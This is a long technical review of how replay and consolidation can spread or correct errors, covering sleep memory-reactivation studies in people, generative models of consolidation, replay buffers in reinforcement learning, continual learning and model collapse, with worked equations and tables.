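In people, researchers use targeted memory reactivation. They pair something a person learns with a sound or smell, then present that cue again while the person sleeps, faintly enough not to wake them. The cue makes the paired memory more likely to reactivate, but researchers can't check what the brain replays in response as precisely as they can in rats.

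Xia, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aversive memories can be weakened during human sleep*, used the method to test whether reactivating newer memories could weaken older ones. On the first evening, participants learned 48 nonsense words, each paired with a different unpleasant image, and then slept. The next evening, they learned pleasant images for half of the words. The experimenters reactivated the pleasant memories while participants slept that night. Afterwards, participants recalled the unpleasant images less well, and the pleasant ones came to mind involuntarily more often. ScienceAlert reports that the study had 37 participants.

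This result supports the idea that offline processing can undo earlier learning, but it doesn't quite show a false belief being corrected, because each word had in fact appeared with both images. The cue favoured the newer memory. It would presumably do the same if the older memory were accurate and the newer one were misinformation, though the study didn't test this.

*Targeted memory reactivation during sleep improves emotional memory modulation following imagery rescripting* reports a preregistered experiment with 80 healthy volunteers. They first went through imagery rescripting, a therapy in which a person reimagines a distressing event from their own past with a different course or ending. Over the next two to five nights at home, a headband that monitored their sleep played some of them words from the rescripted memory, while others heard neutral words or none. The therapy had large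 effects even without the words, but people who heard words from their rescripted memory improved further, and found the memory less vivid and less distressing than the others did.

Cueing can also weaken a fear without a new memory to replace it. *Sleep for cognitive enhancement* describes an experiment by Hauner and colleagues in which people saw faces paired with mild shocks while a particular smell filled the room. Smelling it again during sleep reduced their fear of the faces the next morning.

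Other attempts have found little effect. Schechtman, Lampe and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep reactivation did not boost suppression-induced forgetting*, taught people word pairs such as DIET–CREAM and had them practise keeping the second word out of mind when they saw the first. During a 90-minute nap, the experimenters played a sound that stood for the instruction to suppress, followed by the first word, but this did not increase forgetting. Denis and Payne (2024), in *Targeted Memory Reactivation during Nonrapid Eye Movement Sleep*, found that cueing improved memory for neutral objects in a scene but not for negative ones. In a small trial with patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, one night of cueing after a single therapy session made no difference to most clinical outcomes, according to PsyPost's *Reactivating memories during sleep prompts brain changes linked to PTSD symptom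 relief*. The therapy session had already worked well, which left less room for improvement.

Cues can also weaken memories by disturbing sleep, as in a study described in PsyPost's *Memory reactivation during sleep may not always improve memory consolidation*, where cues that disturbed people's sleep made them forget the cued items. Forgetting after cueing is therefore weak evidence of correction unless the experimenters also show that sleep was undisturbed or that something specific replaced the old memory. Xia's result meets the second condition, because the pleasant images intruded more.

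In the successful studies, as in the mouse experiment, the new content came from outside. In the two studies that set a new memory against an old one, people had learned the new version while awake, and the cue made that version more likely to be processed during sleep. I don't expect sleep to produce the correction unaided, and none of this evidence suggests that it does.

### A network that learns to rebuild its memories

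Computer models of consolidation allow a finer test, because the modeller knows exactly what the network stored and replayed. In *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, Spens and Burgess (2024) propose that the neocortex learns to regenerate events instead of keeping copies of them.

1. A network that represents the hippocampus stores each event after a single exposure. The events are 10,000 simple images.
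2. The program feeds this network random noise. The network settles on one of its stored images, and repeating the process produces a stream of old memories. This is the model's version of replay.
3. A second network, which represents the neocortex, trains on that stream. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that squeezes each image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version.
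4. To test recall, the program gives the second network part of an image, and the network fills in the rest.

Compression produces the errors because a short list of numbers can record that a digit is a 4 and roughly how it slants, but not every quirk of the handwriting. The network fills in the rest with what is typical. When Spens and Burgess trained it on handwritten digits, its reconstructions of each digit were more alike than the originals. Similarly, when the central object in a scene was unusually large or small, the network rebuilt it closer to its usual size, much as people tend to remember a close-up photograph as showing more of the surroundings than it did.

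This drift isn't always harmful. When a memory is vague, the typical case is often the best available guess, so a learner that relies on it may be more accurate on average, though it will remember unusual events less accurately.

Distortion can also appear before the event itself is consolidated. In an extended version of the model, the hippocampus stores a rough description of the event plus the details that the neocortical network predicted badly. Spens and Burgess could adjust how large the prediction error had to be for the hippocampus to store a detail. A higher threshold saved space but made recall less accurate. An observation that flatly contradicts expectations is stored in detail, which gives it some protection from distortion. A mild contradiction may fall below the threshold, and the event is then recalled as the network expected it to be. A false expectation might therefore survive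 many experiences that each contradict it slightly, although Spens and Burgess did not test this.

They did apply the extended model to the word lists used in false-memory experiments. They first trained the autoencoder on simple stories to represent a person's background knowledge of which words go together. Then they had the system store each list and recall it. It often produced the critical lure, and more often for longer lists, as people do.

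That match supports the idea that false memories come from compression. It is not evidence about sleep, because the replay in this simulation built up general knowledge before the system saw the lists, and the lure appeared without any replay of the lists. Spens and Burgess also expect other generative models to behave similarly, so the match doesn't favor their model over the others. They didn't simulate the fading of hippocampal memories, so their results don't show what happens once the detailed copy is gone.

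*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (2026) presents a later model that extends the approach to stories, with a language model as the neocortex. The simulated hippocampus stored the gist of 500 short stories, and the language model trained on reconstructions of them. The language model's versions moved closer to the stored stories during training, but distortions remained.

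### When to stop consolidating

In the Spens–Burgess model, errors arise because the neocortical network keeps too little of each event. In the simulation by Sun and colleagues, where a hippocampal notebook trains a neocortical student, errors arise because the student learns too much from each event, including details that will never recur.

The third part of their model is a teacher, which represents the environment. It takes 100 input numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds some random noise:

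y = w̄·x + ε

where x is the list of inputs, w̄ the list of the teacher's weights, ε the noise and y the output. The student has 100 weights of its own, all starting at zero, and tries to predict y from x. The notebook stores 100 pairs of x and y. In each round of replay it reactivates 100 stored pairs at random, and the student adjusts its weights to reduce its error on them:

Δw = η·(YXᵀ − wXXᵀ)

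Here X and Y hold the reactivated inputs and outputs, w is the student's current weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The noise in a stored example is the same every time the notebook replays it, so a hundred replays of one example don't average the noise out as a hundred new examples would.

How much this matters depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the noise. Sun and colleagues set the two variances to add up to 1, so 80% of the variation in the output is predictable at a ratio of 4, and less than 5% is predictable at a ratio of 0.05.

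A case with a single weight makes the trade-off visible. The figures below follow from the learning rule but are an illustration, not results from the paper. Suppose replay has moved the student's weight a fraction f of the way from zero to the value that best fits the stored examples. Its expected squared error on a new case is

(1 − f)²·S + f²·N/c + N

where S is the variance of the signal, N the variance of the noise, and c how well the stored examples happen to cover that input, with 1 as the average. The first term is what the student has yet to learn, the second is noise that it has learned as if it were a rule, and the third is noise in the new case, which no learner could predict.

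| Signal-to-noise ratio | Coverage (c) | Error before replay | Best fraction to learn | Error at that point | Error after full consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 17% | 0.87 | 4.20 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1.00 | 5% | just under 1.00 | 1.90 |

With ordinary coverage and a ratio of 4, consolidating too much does little harm. Most of the damage comes from inputs that the examples barely cover, where the student does four times worse than if it had learned nothing. At a ratio of 0.05, the student can gain almost nothing from consolidation, and full consolidation nearly doubles the error.

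The damage also appears late. At the learning rate in the paper's main simulations, a weight with ordinary coverage moves 80% of the way to its final value in about 107 rounds. By then the poorly covered weight has moved only 8% of the way, and its error has fallen slightly, to about 0.9. After 2,000 rounds its error is about 2.7. Stopping early works because the student learns well-supported relationships first. Sun and colleagues found that this learning of noise, called overfitting, was worst when the notebook held as many examples as the student had weights. Replay's advantage over seeing each example once was also greatest at that point.

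Sun and colleagues conclude that consolidation should stop where it no longer helps the student predict new cases. The unpredictable remainder stays in the notebook. A learner could find the stopping point by holding out a tenth of its stored examples from training and stopping when its predictions for them start to get worse. It could also estimate the noise from the data, or from how quickly it learns at first. They doubt that the brain holds out memories in this way, and leave open how it might find the stopping point.

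The model's rule protects against noise, but I think it would do little against a consistent falsehood. This limitation matters more for false beliefs than any other feature of the model.

In the model, an arbitrary fact such as the name of France's capital has an infinite signal-to-noise ratio, because it's the same every time. A wrong name repeated just as reliably would also have an infinite ratio, so the student should consolidate it completely. Examples held out from the same notebook would contain the same wrong name, so only new evidence from another source could reveal the error.

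Sun and colleagues' theory predicts that the brain will consolidate frequent but unreliable misinformation less than rare but dependable information. They add that this prediction would fail if the brain used frequency as a shortcut for judging reliability.

Some evidence suggests that frequency does matter. Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023), in *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, recorded rats that ran different numbers of laps on two tracks. The more laps a rat had run on a track, the more often its hippocampus replayed that track during sleep. The hippocampus replayed familiar tracks less often. The theory could still be right, since the brain might replay an experience often but limit what the neocortex learns from it.

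Other evidence fits Sun's theory better. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity*, which sets out a rival model, cites an experiment in which ripples more readily recruited nerve fibres that responded to cues at fixed locations than fibres that responded to cues appearing at random. We would expect this from Sun's theory, but also from the rival model, which favours memories already familiar to the hippocampus.

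The theory can also reproduce the varied patterns of memory loss that follow hippocampal damage, if one assumes that the experiments that found them differed in how predictable their material was. Sun and colleagues call this match inconclusive because nobody yet knows how to measure the predictability of an ordinary experience. A decisive experiment would vary how reliably one event predicts another while keeping the number of repetitions the same, and measure how much memory of each relationship remains without the hippocampus.

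## Replay buffers in reinforcement learning

In the simulation by Sun and colleagues, the environment supplied the answer to every stored example, with some noise. A reinforcement learning program rarely has such complete answers. It learns by trial and error from rewards, and the reward for a good move may arrive hundreds of moves later. The program therefore fills in the missing part of the answer with its own current estimate, and a replay buffer lets it repeat this many times between new experiences.

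### How accurate records spread a false value

The basic method is Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a number below 1. After every action, the program stores a record (s, a, r, s′) of the state, the action, the reward r and the next state s′. During replay it draws records at random and moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target:

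r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the next state. The reward r comes from the record. The rest of the target comes from the program's own estimates, which may be wrong. Researchers call this bootstrapping. It spares the program from waiting until the end of a game to learn whether a move was good.

Suppose a corridor leads from A through B to C, where there is a door that the agent has never opened. Opening it is truly worth 1, but the program's initial estimate happens to be 10. The agent has walked the corridor once and received no reward on the way. With γ = 0.9, and with each update going all the way to its target, replay has this effect:

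| Action | True value | Before replay | After replaying B to C | After replaying A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door at C | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Walk from B to C | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Walk from A to B | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

Both records are accurate, yet replay has spread one false estimate to two more places. Another thousand passes would not change the three estimates, because they are now consistent with each other. The agent can correct them only by opening the door, but replay then spreads the correction as readily as it spread the error. Once the agent opens the door and receives 1, further replay lowers the other two estimates to 0.9 and 0.81.

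An agent that acts on these estimates will soon discover the mistake, as the mice with a false reward memory did. But if the program valued the door at −10 and another exit at 0.5, the maximum would be 0.5, and the agent would never open the door unless it sometimes acted at random.

Taking a maximum also turns random errors into overestimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. The higher estimate is 1 too high three times out of four, so the target is too high by 0.5 on average. With ten such actions, the average error is almost 1.

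In the corridor, discounting shrinks the error at each step back. In a neural network the error can grow instead, because changing one estimate also changes others. For example, a network with a single weight w might value one state at w and the next at 2w, when both are truly worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, replaying the unrewarded move from the first state to the second gives the first a target of 0.9 × 2w, or 1.8w. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to its target, w grows by 8% per replay, and after a hundred replays it is about 2,200 times its original size.

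### Replay without new experience

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) tested what happens when an agent can't try actions for itself. They trained two agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, an algorithm related to Q-learning that handles continuous actions such as joint movements. One agent acted and filled a buffer with its experience, while the other learned only from that buffer.

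"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" compared an agent that filled a replay buffer by acting with a passive agent that only learned from the buffer. The experiment used three buffers, each with a million steps of experience. The first came from an agent that varied its actions a great deal, so it covered many situations. The second grew while both agents trained on it, and the third came from an agent that was already an expert. The passive agent did much worse than the acting agent in all three cases. With the second buffer, the gap was large in every trial, and the passive agent's value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable. Both agents had identical records, so the difference lay in whether an agent tested its own mistakes by acting on them.

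Expert records did not help either. The passive agent soon preferred actions that the expert had never taken, because it had no evidence against its high estimates of them. Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error and point out that it cannot be corrected without new data.

One remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains an extra network to propose actions similar to those in the buffer. The agent adjusts the proposals slightly and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. In every test, including one in which the recorded expert acted randomly 30% of the time, BCQ matched or beat the agent that had filled the buffer. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar pattern in Atari games. Standard algorithms trained on fixed records did worse than the policy that had collected those records, and a version of BCQ did better than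 the other algorithms.

BCQ leaves the false estimate of the door in place but stops the program from using it. The drawback is that the agent cannot discover a good action that nobody has tried. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes overestimation in this setting as difficult to solve, and proposes building targets from actions whose values are less uncertain.

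### When new experience fails to correct the error

Letting an agent act does not always correct its errors. If a task lasts only one step, the reward itself is the target, so an agent that overrates an action will choose it, receive the true reward and lower its estimate. In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this corrective feedback. In a longer task, the source of an error may be several steps ahead, in a state that the agent seldom reaches. Returning to the earlier state then only copies the later error again.

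They illustrate this with a tree of seven states, with one at the top, two below it and four at the bottom, where the rewards are. Every attempt starts at the top, so an agent that chooses evenly between left and right visits the top state every time but any given bottom state only one time in four. The buffer fills with records whose targets depend on poorly estimated values. The network in the example also shares estimates between similar-looking states, so a bad update in one place can make a correct value elsewhere wrong. Updating the bottom states first avoids most of these problems.

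Kumar and colleagues gave the agent every possible transition in several small environments to rule out missing data as the cause. When the agent trained on the states its latest policy would visit, it sometimes settled permanently on wrong values. Training on a replay buffer made this less common, but the error in the values still sometimes rose sharply, even after performance had been nearly optimal. In one run, value estimates for the states the agent visited most tended to become less accurate for long stretches.

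They also proved that in some environments with 2^H states, Q-learning with a replay buffer needs a number of rounds at least proportional to γ^−H, if it succeeds at all. This bound grows exponentially in H, but slowly when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.9 and H = 20, the environment has about a million states and γ^−H is only about 8. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem is that the problem matters in practice.

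Their remedy gives each replayed record a weight proportional to

exp(−γ·Δ/τ)

where Δ is the estimated error in the value of the next state and τ controls how strongly that error counts. Records with trustworthy targets get more weight. On a benchmark of ten robot-arm tasks learned together, this raised the success rate by 50% over soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that also learns from a buffer. After 500,000 steps, the reweighted program had made progress on seven of the tasks and plain SAC on three. The gains on easier benchmarks were small. One weakness is that a network learns Δ by bootstrapping too, so it may badly misjudge an action that the agent has never tried.

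Kumar and colleagues also tested prioritized replay, which replays records more often the further their targets are from the current estimate. It did poorly on the robot-arm tasks. A large difference can mean the program has something to learn, but it can also mean the target is wrong, in which case replaying the record more often spreads the error.

### Too much replay too early

The replay ratio is the number of training updates per step of new experience. A high ratio lets a program learn more from each step, which matters when experience is hard to collect, but it also makes the program train more on its early records before it has much else to learn from.

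Early records are replayed more often than later ones even at an ordinary replay ratio. Suppose a buffer keeps everything and the program samples from it uniformly after every step. By the millionth step, it will have replayed the 1,000th record about ten times as often as the 500,000th, because the older record has been available for longer and the buffer held fewer records early on.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 records, trained its SAC program on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training with one update per step. After almost a million new steps, the robot had still not recovered. The extra updates increased the total by only about a tenth, so the amount of training alone can't easily explain the failure. The problem was that so much of the training came early and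 used so few records.

Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would train a real system like that, but nine updates per step were also enough to make the robot perform badly. They then gave the failed agent's buffer to a new agent with a fresh network. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The buffer had contained enough good evidence, but the old network had been unable to learn from it.

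This is much stronger evidence of resistance to correction than the sleep experiments provide. However, the entrenched problem was poor behaviour together with a reduced ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity, rather than one identifiable false belief.

The remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the network's weights to random values while keeping the buffer. Nikishin and colleagues tried this with SAC and with two algorithms that learn from images, SPR and DrQ. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, and the two benchmarks use different scales.

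| Algorithm and benchmark | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | 569 | 762 |

At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's score. Performance fell after each reset but usually recovered quickly, because the program could relearn from its buffer. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful. Keeping the raw records let the program discard a bad summary of its experience and make a better one.

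The cause of primacy bias is disputed. Nikishin and colleagues blamed overfitting to the first experiences. Hussing and colleagues argued in 2024 that the main cause is runaway value estimates, which arise because the agent has tried few actions early on. *MAD-TD* (2024) supports the second view. It reports that more updates per step increase overestimation, and traces the instability to wrong values for untried actions. If that is right, much of the primacy bias comes from these wrong values, which frequent updates amplify until they grow out of control.

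### Planning with invented states

*MAD-TD* stabilized training at high replay ratios, without resets, by adding records generated by a learned model of the world. Such a model predicts the next state and reward for any action, including actions the agent has never taken. Training on these predictions as if they were real experience is an old idea called Dyna. The predictions can fill gaps in a buffer, but they can also be wrong.

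In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) built a test called Borderworld, a 42-by-42 grid with a reward at the centre and a border that the agent cannot enter. They gave the agent a model that was accurate except that it predicted the agent could step into the border. They set every initial value to 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal. Because the agent could never stand on a border square, experience could never directly lower that square's value.

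Three of the tested planning methods update the values of real squares towards those of simulated squares. This spread high values from the border to the squares beside it. The agents improved a little, then stopped improving and kept heading for the wall. Two methods that update only towards the values of real squares avoided the problem and collected far more reward over 250,000 steps.

Borderworld was designed to produce this failure, so the researchers also tested the methods on three standard tasks, with models learned from 100,000 steps of data. In two of the tasks, the three vulnerable methods did worse than Q-learning with no planning. In the third, balancing a pole on a cart, two of those methods did better than Q-learning, so updating towards simulated states is not always harmful.

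Some methods improved when the model kept learning while the agent acted, but the overall pattern remained, possibly because falsely low values keep the agent away from places where its model is wrong.

The best of the main methods runs the model backwards. Starting from a state the agent actually visited, it predicts which earlier states and actions could have led there. It then updates the values of those earlier states using the predicted rewards and the value of the visited state. A faulty model can still predict an earlier state that doesn't exist, but the error mostly affects the value of that nonexistent state. With fixed models, this method did better than the other three main variants in all three tasks.

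These results are compatible with the success of *MAD-TD*. A model's prediction about an untried action can be useful if it is more accurate than the value estimate it helps to correct. In Borderworld, however, the model led the program to rely on values that had no basis.

### Wrong labels and badly chosen examples

Continual classification also uses replay buffers. A network learns some categories, then others, and keeps a few old examples to prevent catastrophic forgetting. It may also generate its own examples. In a small experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replaying self-generated data eliminated forgetting. The targets are usually labels from people or other systems, so bootstrapping is not the problem, though the labels may be wrong.

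A single mislabelled picture has little influence in a stream of thousands. But if the program keeps only ten pictures of each category and one has the wrong label, that picture usually makes up a tenth of the network's training data for that category from then on, because no new pictures of it are arriving.

*Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (2021) found that wrong labels make forgetting worse. Its method filters out suspect examples before they enter the buffer, and it performed significantly better than many combinations of existing methods for continual learning and for noisy labels. Such a filter should work best when mistakes are scattered. If most pictures of wolves are labeled "dog", the filter may flag the correct labels instead.

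Replay can do harm even when every label is correct. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting*, proved this for linear models with noiseless data and a single solution that fits every task. Their construction uses three examples:

1. The first task contains examples 1 and 2, and the network learns both perfectly.
2. The second task contains example 3, which shares no features with example 1 but some with example 2. Learning it disturbs the answer to example 2 and leaves example 1 alone.
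3. If the program replays example 2 during the second task, it restores that answer partly by changing weights that example 1 also uses. The error moves from example 2 to example 1.

Now suppose that example 1 appears in nearly every earlier task and example 2 in only one. The average error on earlier tasks shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows if nothing is replayed, but not if example 2 is replayed. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also proved that for some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average.

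Replay can also increase forgetting in ordinary neural networks. When a network learned to tell handwritten 0s from 6s and then 1s from 7s, replaying two old examples increased forgetting, while replaying four or more reduced it. When the tasks were 0 against 1 and then 6 against 7, replay always helped. According to the theory, replay cannot increase forgetting if there would be none without it. Nor can it do so on average if the two tasks are different enough, meaning that the angle between them in the model's geometry is more than 45 degrees.

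Other theoretical work is more favourable to replay. *Understanding the Forgetting of (Replay-Based) Continual Learning via Feature Learning* (Wan et al., 2025) shows that replay widens the range of relationships between tasks for which forgetting is harmless. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that task order matters even when a program replays all its past data, and that learning the tasks with the clearest signal first can help prevent forgetting. The proof by Mahdaviyeh and colleagues is best read as a warning about very small buffers and closely related tasks.

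*Forget Forgetting* (2025) reports that a large buffer of old examples reduces forgetting but leaves the network less able to learn new tasks. If some of those examples are wrong or out of date, the same stability would make it harder to correct what the network learned from them.

### How far the problems persist at high replay ratios

Standard algorithms usually keep the replay ratio at 1 to avoid overfitting, according to *R2R2* (2026), but recent ones often use about 20. The recent algorithms rely on safeguards such as averaging over several value networks, adding simulated records, or normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. So a high replay ratio no longer reliably causes failure.

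The underlying weakness remains in many systems. *FIRE* (2026) describes loss of plasticity at high replay ratios as severe. One of its tests paired SAC with SimBa, a recent network design. Without resets, this combination had failed to benefit from replay ratios above 1. *FIRE* replaces full resets with a gentler adjustment of the weights, which did as well or better. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) notes that full resets cause regular drops in performance and that nobody fully understands why they work. *AltNet* (2025) notes that the cause of plasticity loss is not fully understood either.

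*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) trained SAC on three simulated robot tasks at replay ratios of 1, 4 and 8, with varying amounts of random noise in the agent's observations. On the two harder tasks, resets, normalization or both generally improved final performance. Across all three tasks, resets alone worked best under observation noise, and their advantage grew as the noise increased. In the worst case, a four-legged robot with very noisy observations and neither resets nor normalization, value estimates became far too high and training never recovered.

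Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping value estimates stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early, noisy records. The easiest task was an exception, because noise there seemed to help the network stay able to learn. They ran each setting only five times and tested no ratio above 8, so their study cannot show how well the newer algorithms would perform with noise at a ratio of 20.

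Similar problems have appeared in language models trained by reinforcement learning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that when a model trains on problems with checkable answers, what it learns early can later hinder it on hard mathematics. This primacy bias is not necessarily caused by replay.

*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) tests replay directly. It reuses the answers that a small language model produced during a reinforcement learning run on mathematics problems, training a fresh copy of the starting model on them in the same order and with the same rewards and settings. The copy would have followed the original exactly if every calculation had been identical, but tiny numerical differences grew by several orders of magnitude until the copy's performance collapsed.

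As with Hopper, the original learner produced its own answers and the copy only replayed them. Once the copy had drifted, it would have given different answers from the recorded ones, so the rewards no longer tested its own mistakes. When the copy was instead trained on the same records with maximum likelihood, which makes recorded answers more probable, it stayed close to the original run and did not collapse.

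## Model collapse and generative replay

A replay buffer holds records of real experience, though it may be small or badly sampled. Some learners keep no buffer and instead rehearse on data they generate themselves. This saves space and avoids storing private data, but each round of rehearsal can copy the mistakes of the previous round.

### Rehearsing on invented examples

In generative replay, a network learns to imitate its past inputs, and the imitations take the place of stored examples. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, used two networks: a generator that produces images and a solver that classifies them. A new task proceeds in four steps:

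1. The old generator produces images like those from earlier tasks.
2. The old solver labels them.
3. The program mixes these labelled images with real examples of the new task.
4. A new generator learns to imitate the whole mixture, and a new solver learns to classify it. The program then discards the real examples.

Errors can enter at either of the first two steps. If the generator seldom produces a 7 with a crossbar, the next generator has fewer examples to learn from and may produce even fewer. If the old solver labels a certain kind of 4 as a 9, the new solver learns that label. The learner gets new evidence only about the new task, and real examples of other digits don't contradict the label.

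Training on generated data can reduce accuracy only slightly. Shin and colleagues trained one solver on real handwritten digits and then four more in succession, each only on the output of the previous pair of networks. Accuracy fell from 98.81% to 98.56%, so the last solver made about a fifth more mistakes than the first. The figures don't show whether the later solvers made the same mistakes as the first.

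In a harder test, networks learned the digits two at a time, starting with 0 and 1. By the fifth task, the replayed images of 0 and 1 came from a fourth generator, which had learned them from a third, and so on back to the first, which had learned from real images. A network without replay forgot the earlier digits completely. Generative replay did nearly as well as replaying the real images. It did worse on photographs of house numbers, and Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on the quality of the generator.

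The oldest memories are copied the most. *Marginal Replay vs Conditional Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) adds that a program will forget, though not catastrophically, if it generates only a fixed number of examples each time to keep the amount of training constant.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) distinguishes catastrophic forgetting from model collapse, in which a model loses variety and accuracy because it trains repeatedly on model-generated data. Generative replay protects against catastrophic forgetting but carries some risk of model collapse.

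### How a bell curve collapses

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

Both stages appear in a simple learner. Suppose a program has 100 measurements from a bell curve with a variance of 1. It estimates the curve's average and variance, draws 100 new numbers from the estimated curve, discards the old ones and estimates again from the new ones.

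Maximum likelihood, the standard method, estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the numbers from their own average. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the estimate comes out slightly low. With n numbers, the expected variance is multiplied by (n − 1)/n each round. For n = 100, that factor is 0.99, so after 100 rounds about 37% of the variance remains on average (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

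Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, but the curve still collapses. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the expected variance then stays constant while the variance in each run tends to zero. Both can happen because each update multiplies the variance by a random factor. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original value, so random rises and falls shrink the variance in most runs, while a few runs with very high variance keep the average constant. The figures below follow from the updating rules for n = 100.

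| Estimate of variance | Average after 100 rounds | Typical (median) run after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (divide by n) | 37% | about 13% |
| Corrected (divide by n − 1) | 100% | about 36% |

This agrees with *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which treats repeated retraining as a random walk and finds that biased estimates speed up collapse.

The centre of the curve also drifts. With maximum likelihood, the centres after 100 rounds would be scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of about 0.8, while the curve from a typical run would have a standard deviation of only about 0.36. The program ends up with a narrow range of values around the wrong point, similar to a confident false belief.

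Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds this kind of collapse takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, n. They also studied a model that learns only how often each word occurs. If a word appears λ times in the original data, the chance that the model still produces it after k rounds is at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). After ten rounds, a word that appeared 100 times is almost certain to survive, but the lower bound for a word that appeared five times is only 39%.

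### Three sources of error

The bell-curve example contains only sampling error, which arises because a finite sample never matches its source exactly. Shumailov and colleagues identify two others.

Model error arises when the model cannot represent the true distribution of the data. If the data form two separate humps and the model fits a single bell curve, it will predict many values in the gap between them, however much data it has. Without the other kinds of error, this error occurs only once, because a bell curve can copy another bell curve perfectly. Fitting error comes from the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the true distribution.

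Fitting error is more likely than sampling error to make a falsehood grow steadily, because it may push the model in the same direction every round, while sampling error pushes in a random direction. Training a model on its own word probabilities, instead of on text sampled from them, removes some sampling error but leaves the other two types of error.

Shumailov and colleagues tested all three together in OPT-125m, a small language model. They trained it on real encyclopedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is lower when a model gives more probability to real text. They then used the model to continue every passage in the training set, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. Later models lost part of the original improvement, but the loss was minor when each round also included a random tenth of the original data.

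Later models produced more text that the original model rated as highly probable, and also some that it would never have produced. So they lost variety and gained new errors. The experiment probably exaggerates the loss of variety, because it generated text by beam search, which favors the most likely continuations instead of sampling from the full range.

One published example started from a passage about medieval church towers. The first model described an "18th-century" church that dated from the late 19th century. The next model wrote about St. Peter's Basilica "in Buenos Aires", and by the fifth round the text was about translations into more than 100 languages. Later mistakes replaced the first one rather than strengthening it. A single example is weak evidence, but an entrenched false belief would have persisted across rounds.

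### Replacing old data or adding to it

In most early experiments on collapse, each round's synthetic data replaced the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data on the internet accumulate instead. They trained series of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose every round when each model's stories replaced the previous training data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it.

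The accumulating models also had more data, which might have explained their advantage. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave the replacement models synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. These models still got worse, though more slowly.

Accumulation also worked for a model that generates the shapes of molecules, but less well for one that generates faces. The face model's error kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared.

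They explain the difference with linear regression, in which a model predicts an output as a weighted sum of its inputs. Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved that under replacement the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Under accumulation, the estimated weights after n rounds are

truth + E₁ + E₂/2 + E₃/3 + … + Eₙ/n

where each E is the error that the noise in one round's data would cause alone. The second round supplies half of the training data at that point, so its noise counts half as much, and the third round's counts a third. Squaring these fractions gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In the table, 1 is the error of the model trained on the original data.

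| Models trained | Synthetic data replace old data | Replacement with growing synthetic sets (approximate) | All data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

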